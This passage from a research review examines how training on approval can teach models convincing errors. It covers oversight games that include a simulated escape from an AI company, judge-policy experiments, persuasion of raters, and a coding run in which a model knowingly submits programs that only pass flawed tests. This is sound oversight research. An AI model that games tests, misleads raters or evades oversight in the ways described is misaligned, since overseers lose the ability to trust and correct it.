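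Each rating depends in turn on the model's general ability, which they took from the public rankings of Chatbot Arena. Below some minimum ability, the rating in the game is flat. It then rises in a straight line until further ability brings no more benefit. On the sloping part,

$$E_{\text{overseer}} - E_{\text{overseen}} = \text{constant} + m_1 g_{\text{overseer}} - m_2 g_{\text{overseen}}$$

where $g$ is general ability, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the slopes for the two roles. This gives a precise way to state the disagreement. If the general gap alone matters, the slopes are equal. If only the overseer matters, $m_2$ is zero.

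Engels and colleagues found that the slope of performance against general ability differed between games. In the party game Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, but villagers improved faster at finding the impostor than impostors did at hiding. In a game about hidden faults in code, ability helped the model that inserted the faults more than the one that searched for them. Stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but they were no better at hiding it once they had.

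Stronger overseers did better in debates on one set of questions and in a simulated escape from an AI company, while the ability of the AIs they oversaw made little difference. These results fit the view that success depends on the overseer's ability better than the view that it depends strictly on the gap between overseer and AI, so the paper's evidence for its model of oversight is mixed.

The paper also estimates how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 Elo points above its overseer, a lead at which the model would win about 10 of 11 direct comparisons. Even with the best number of intermediate overseers, the estimated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults, 9.4% for the simulated escape and 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is also discouraging, because a judge who guessed would be right in half of the debates.

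These figures are extrapolations from straight lines fitted to short games. The models evaded oversight only because they were instructed to, and they weren't trained on the overseer's approval. The results support the general idea that relative ability can matter, but they don't show that it determines the rate at which training produces convincing errors.

### Wang's crossed experiment

Wang tested the two accounts during training with the 12 pairings of policy and judge described earlier, running each pairing two to four times. Most of the eight judges were larger than the policy they judged, and all gave a verdict without reasoning first.

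Better judges tended to be exploited less deeply. Wang measured depth of exploitation as the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150, and judge quality as the area under the ROC curve before training. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the capability gap was only −0.30, with an interval that included zero.

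Wang also chose two comparisons in advance to test the accounts against each other. The gap here is the log odds of the judge's area under the curve minus the log odds of the policy's accuracy, so a larger gap means the judge is further ahead. The gap account predicts that the judge in the pairing with the larger gap will last at least as long before being fooled and will be fooled no more deeply.

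| Comparison | Policy and judge (billions of parameters) | Gap | Judge's area under the curve | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 3 | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 and 7 | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both comparisons went against the gap account. In the first, the judge that was further ahead of its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner and twice as deeply. In both, the judge with the larger lead was also the worse judge, which fits the judge account. But it also faced a weaker policy, which writes more wrong answers for training to reinforce, so judge quality may not fully explain the results.

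The experiment couldn't formally separate the two accounts. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's score minus one of two constants, so the gap and the score rise and fall together within each policy. The 95% interval for the difference between their correlations with depth ran from −0.95 to 0.00. The evidence on speed was even weaker, since neither measure clearly correlated with how soon exploitation began.

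The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, where people most expect trouble. One judge was smaller than its policy (0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion), but they were about equally able: the judge solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%. The policy began exploiting this judge no sooner than it did a comparable larger one. By the end, it fooled both judges almost completely, so the study could not show a difference in the extent of exploitation.

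In the gold-reward control, only the larger policy clearly improved. The experiment on the smaller policy therefore shows how quickly errors become convincing when training has little chance of making the policy more correct.

Wang also tested whether measurements taken before training could predict the depth of exploitation. On three new judges, the original area under the curve ranked all three correctly, while a specially selected alternative put one pair in the wrong order. A random ordering of three judges would be correct one time in six, so this result only weakly supports using the area as a warning sign.

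A larger version would be practical. Four policies and four judges, with some policies clearly more able than the judges and some clearly less, would give 16 pairings. Researchers could then estimate separate effects for policy and judge and test whether they are equal and opposite, as the strict gap account requires. Running each pairing three times would take 48 runs, plus gold-reward controls for every policy. Wang's 46 runs and their analysis took about 67 hours of processor time. Reasoning judges and larger policies would cost far more, and human raters would cost even more than that.

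### Asking or training models to argue for wrong answers

Researchers can ask or train a model to argue for wrong answers, then measure how often raters approve those answers. This directly estimates the model's ability to mislead raters. It could give a warning before ordinary training has produced any misleading behaviour, whereas the designs described so far rely on training to produce convincing errors.

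The early experiments mostly used consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and a judge may question it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), consultants argued for the wrong answer half of the time. People who couldn't read the source text were right 78% of the time with a consultant, 60% with no help, and 88% when two models argued for opposite answers. Language-model judges were right only 54% of the time with a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human errors in such experiments to consultants that obscure the relevant evidence.

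Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Assigning the answer measures how persuasive a model can be when it is wrong. Letting the model choose is closer to ordinary use, so it better measures what the model tends to do. When consultants chose, weak judges found them equally convincing whether their answers were right or wrong. Training on those verdicts would have rewarded the consultants' mistakes as much as their correct answers.

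Training can raise the estimate, as it did for the "sneaky" policy of Kirchner and colleagues. But people still judged the policy's solutions fairly accurately, and the result comes from a pilot study that the paper describes as potentially flawed.

An FPR measured in this way can be too low if the model refuses to argue for a falsehood, argues badly because ordinary training gave it little practice, or is assigned a wrong answer less plausible than the errors it makes by itself. It can also be too high, because training that directly rewards wrong answers may produce more persuasive errors than ordinary training on approval would. A low rate after serious attempts to raise it is therefore more reassuring than a low rate from a single instruction.

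The break-even calculation also requires an estimate of how much correctness is lost to persuasion, which experiments that assign the model its answers can't provide. Researchers can estimate this loss by training a copy of the policy for approval alone, letting it choose its own answers, and comparing its correctness with that of a control trained on the gold reward. Raters should also judge correct arguments from the same model, because otherwise they may learn that everything in the study is wrong and reject it all.

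### Tests of deliberate misleading

A policy can pass the break-even point without having any information that its answers are wrong. To test whether it misleads on purpose, researchers can later show the policy its own answer, without its original reasoning or any score, and ask whether the answer is correct.

Beigi and colleagues asked such questions throughout training. In one example, the model solved a task honestly at step 20. At step 40, it submitted a program that passed the flawed tests without solving the task, and in its reasoning it counted the program as a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that the program didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. The visible behaviour was the same at steps 40 and 140, but only step 140 provides good evidence of a deliberate choice.

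Recognising an error on review doesn't prove that the policy noticed it while writing, because checking is often easier than solving. A stronger test would give the policy the same problems twice, telling it once that a hurried rater will mark its answers and once that they will be marked against a complete answer key. If it gives more correct answers in the second case, it was able to do better in the first. The order should be random and the effort allowed should be the same, since a policy might work harder when it expects strict marking.

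The flawed tests in this experiment were programs. It might be easier for a model to predict what a short program will accept than what a person will believe, so researchers need to test the same questions with human raters.

### Gradual or sudden change

Testing models of increasing size gives useful warning only if the next step up in size resembles the previous ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave reasons to doubt that it will. They trained policies of widely varying sizes on nine imperfect rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. True performance fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly as models grew.

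In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of the cars, while the real aim was short journeys. Smaller policies let cars join the motorway, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which kept the many cars already on the motorway moving quickly and left the others stuck. This change would have been hard to predict from the trend among smaller policies. However, these were small control systems trained on hand-written rewards, and no raters were involved.

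The break-even example shows how gradual gains in ability could cause a sudden loss of correctness. If the FPR for convincing errors rises from 38% to 40%, the reward for persuasion rises from 0.536 to 0.55, passing the honest strategy's constant 0.54. A policy that then switched to persuasion would go from 40% correct to 30%, while approval rose by only one percentage point. In practice, a policy may shift its effort gradually or never discover persuasion, so the drop needn't be this sharp.

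A recent coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows a similar contrast between skills that develop steadily and behavior that changes quickly. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100, then fell to 0.12. Cheating rose to about 65% over the last sixty steps. Before cheating became common, the model got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting what the flawed tests would accept, and then at reasoning about how to exploit them. Its answers to direct questions helped forecast later cheating even while little of it was visible.

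Evidence across model sizes is more limited. Among the sizes for which Raychev and colleagues could date the decline, it came earlier in each larger model, but four sizes are too few to distinguish a smooth trend from a jump. Wang used two policy sizes and acknowledges that two sizes can't rule out a threshold. In the model Engels and colleagues use, performance stays flat until a minimum ability is reached and then rises steadily, so several flat results in a row wouldn't be evidence that the next will be flat.

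Nobody has measured human raters' false positive rate (FPR) across policies of varying ability closely enough to say which pattern applies to them. Studies should therefore track overall correctness, the FPR for convincing errors, and the correctness lost to persuasion, since the last two may change steadily before overall correctness falls.

### Confounds and required controls

All of these designs need gold labels that stay out of the reward, and raters who don't know which policy produced each output.

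| Design | What it could reveal in advance | What it confounds | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single before-and-after comparison | Almost nothing beyond the policy tested | Persuasiveness with a changed mix of errors | Matched errors; gold-reward control |
| Checkpoint curves | Falling discrimination before correctness drops in the same run | Ability with time spent adapting to the raters | Gold-reward checkpoints of equal correctness; repeated runs |
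| Ladder of model sizes | A trend that may extend to the next model | Persuasiveness with learning speed and task difficulty | Plots against KL divergence; gold-reward control at each size; closely spaced sizes |
| Ladder of rater strength and time | Which raters fail first, and whether more time or skill helps | Rater strength with the kind of limitation; old tricks with new ones | Ranking of raters on this policy's outputs; retraining against each rater |
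| Both ladders crossed | Whether the policy, the rater or the gap between them drives exploitation | Gap with rater quality, if there are too few policies | At least four policies and four raters; policies above and below the raters' ability; repeated runs |
| Models asked or trained to argue for wrong answers | Ability to mislead before ordinary training produces it | Ability with willingness; assigned errors with natural ones | Correct arguments by the same model; both prompting and training; a condition where the model chooses its answer |
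| Separate questions about the policy's own answers | Whether the policy can recognise errors that it submits | Recognition on review with awareness while writing | Random variation in the marking the policy expects; equal effort allowed |
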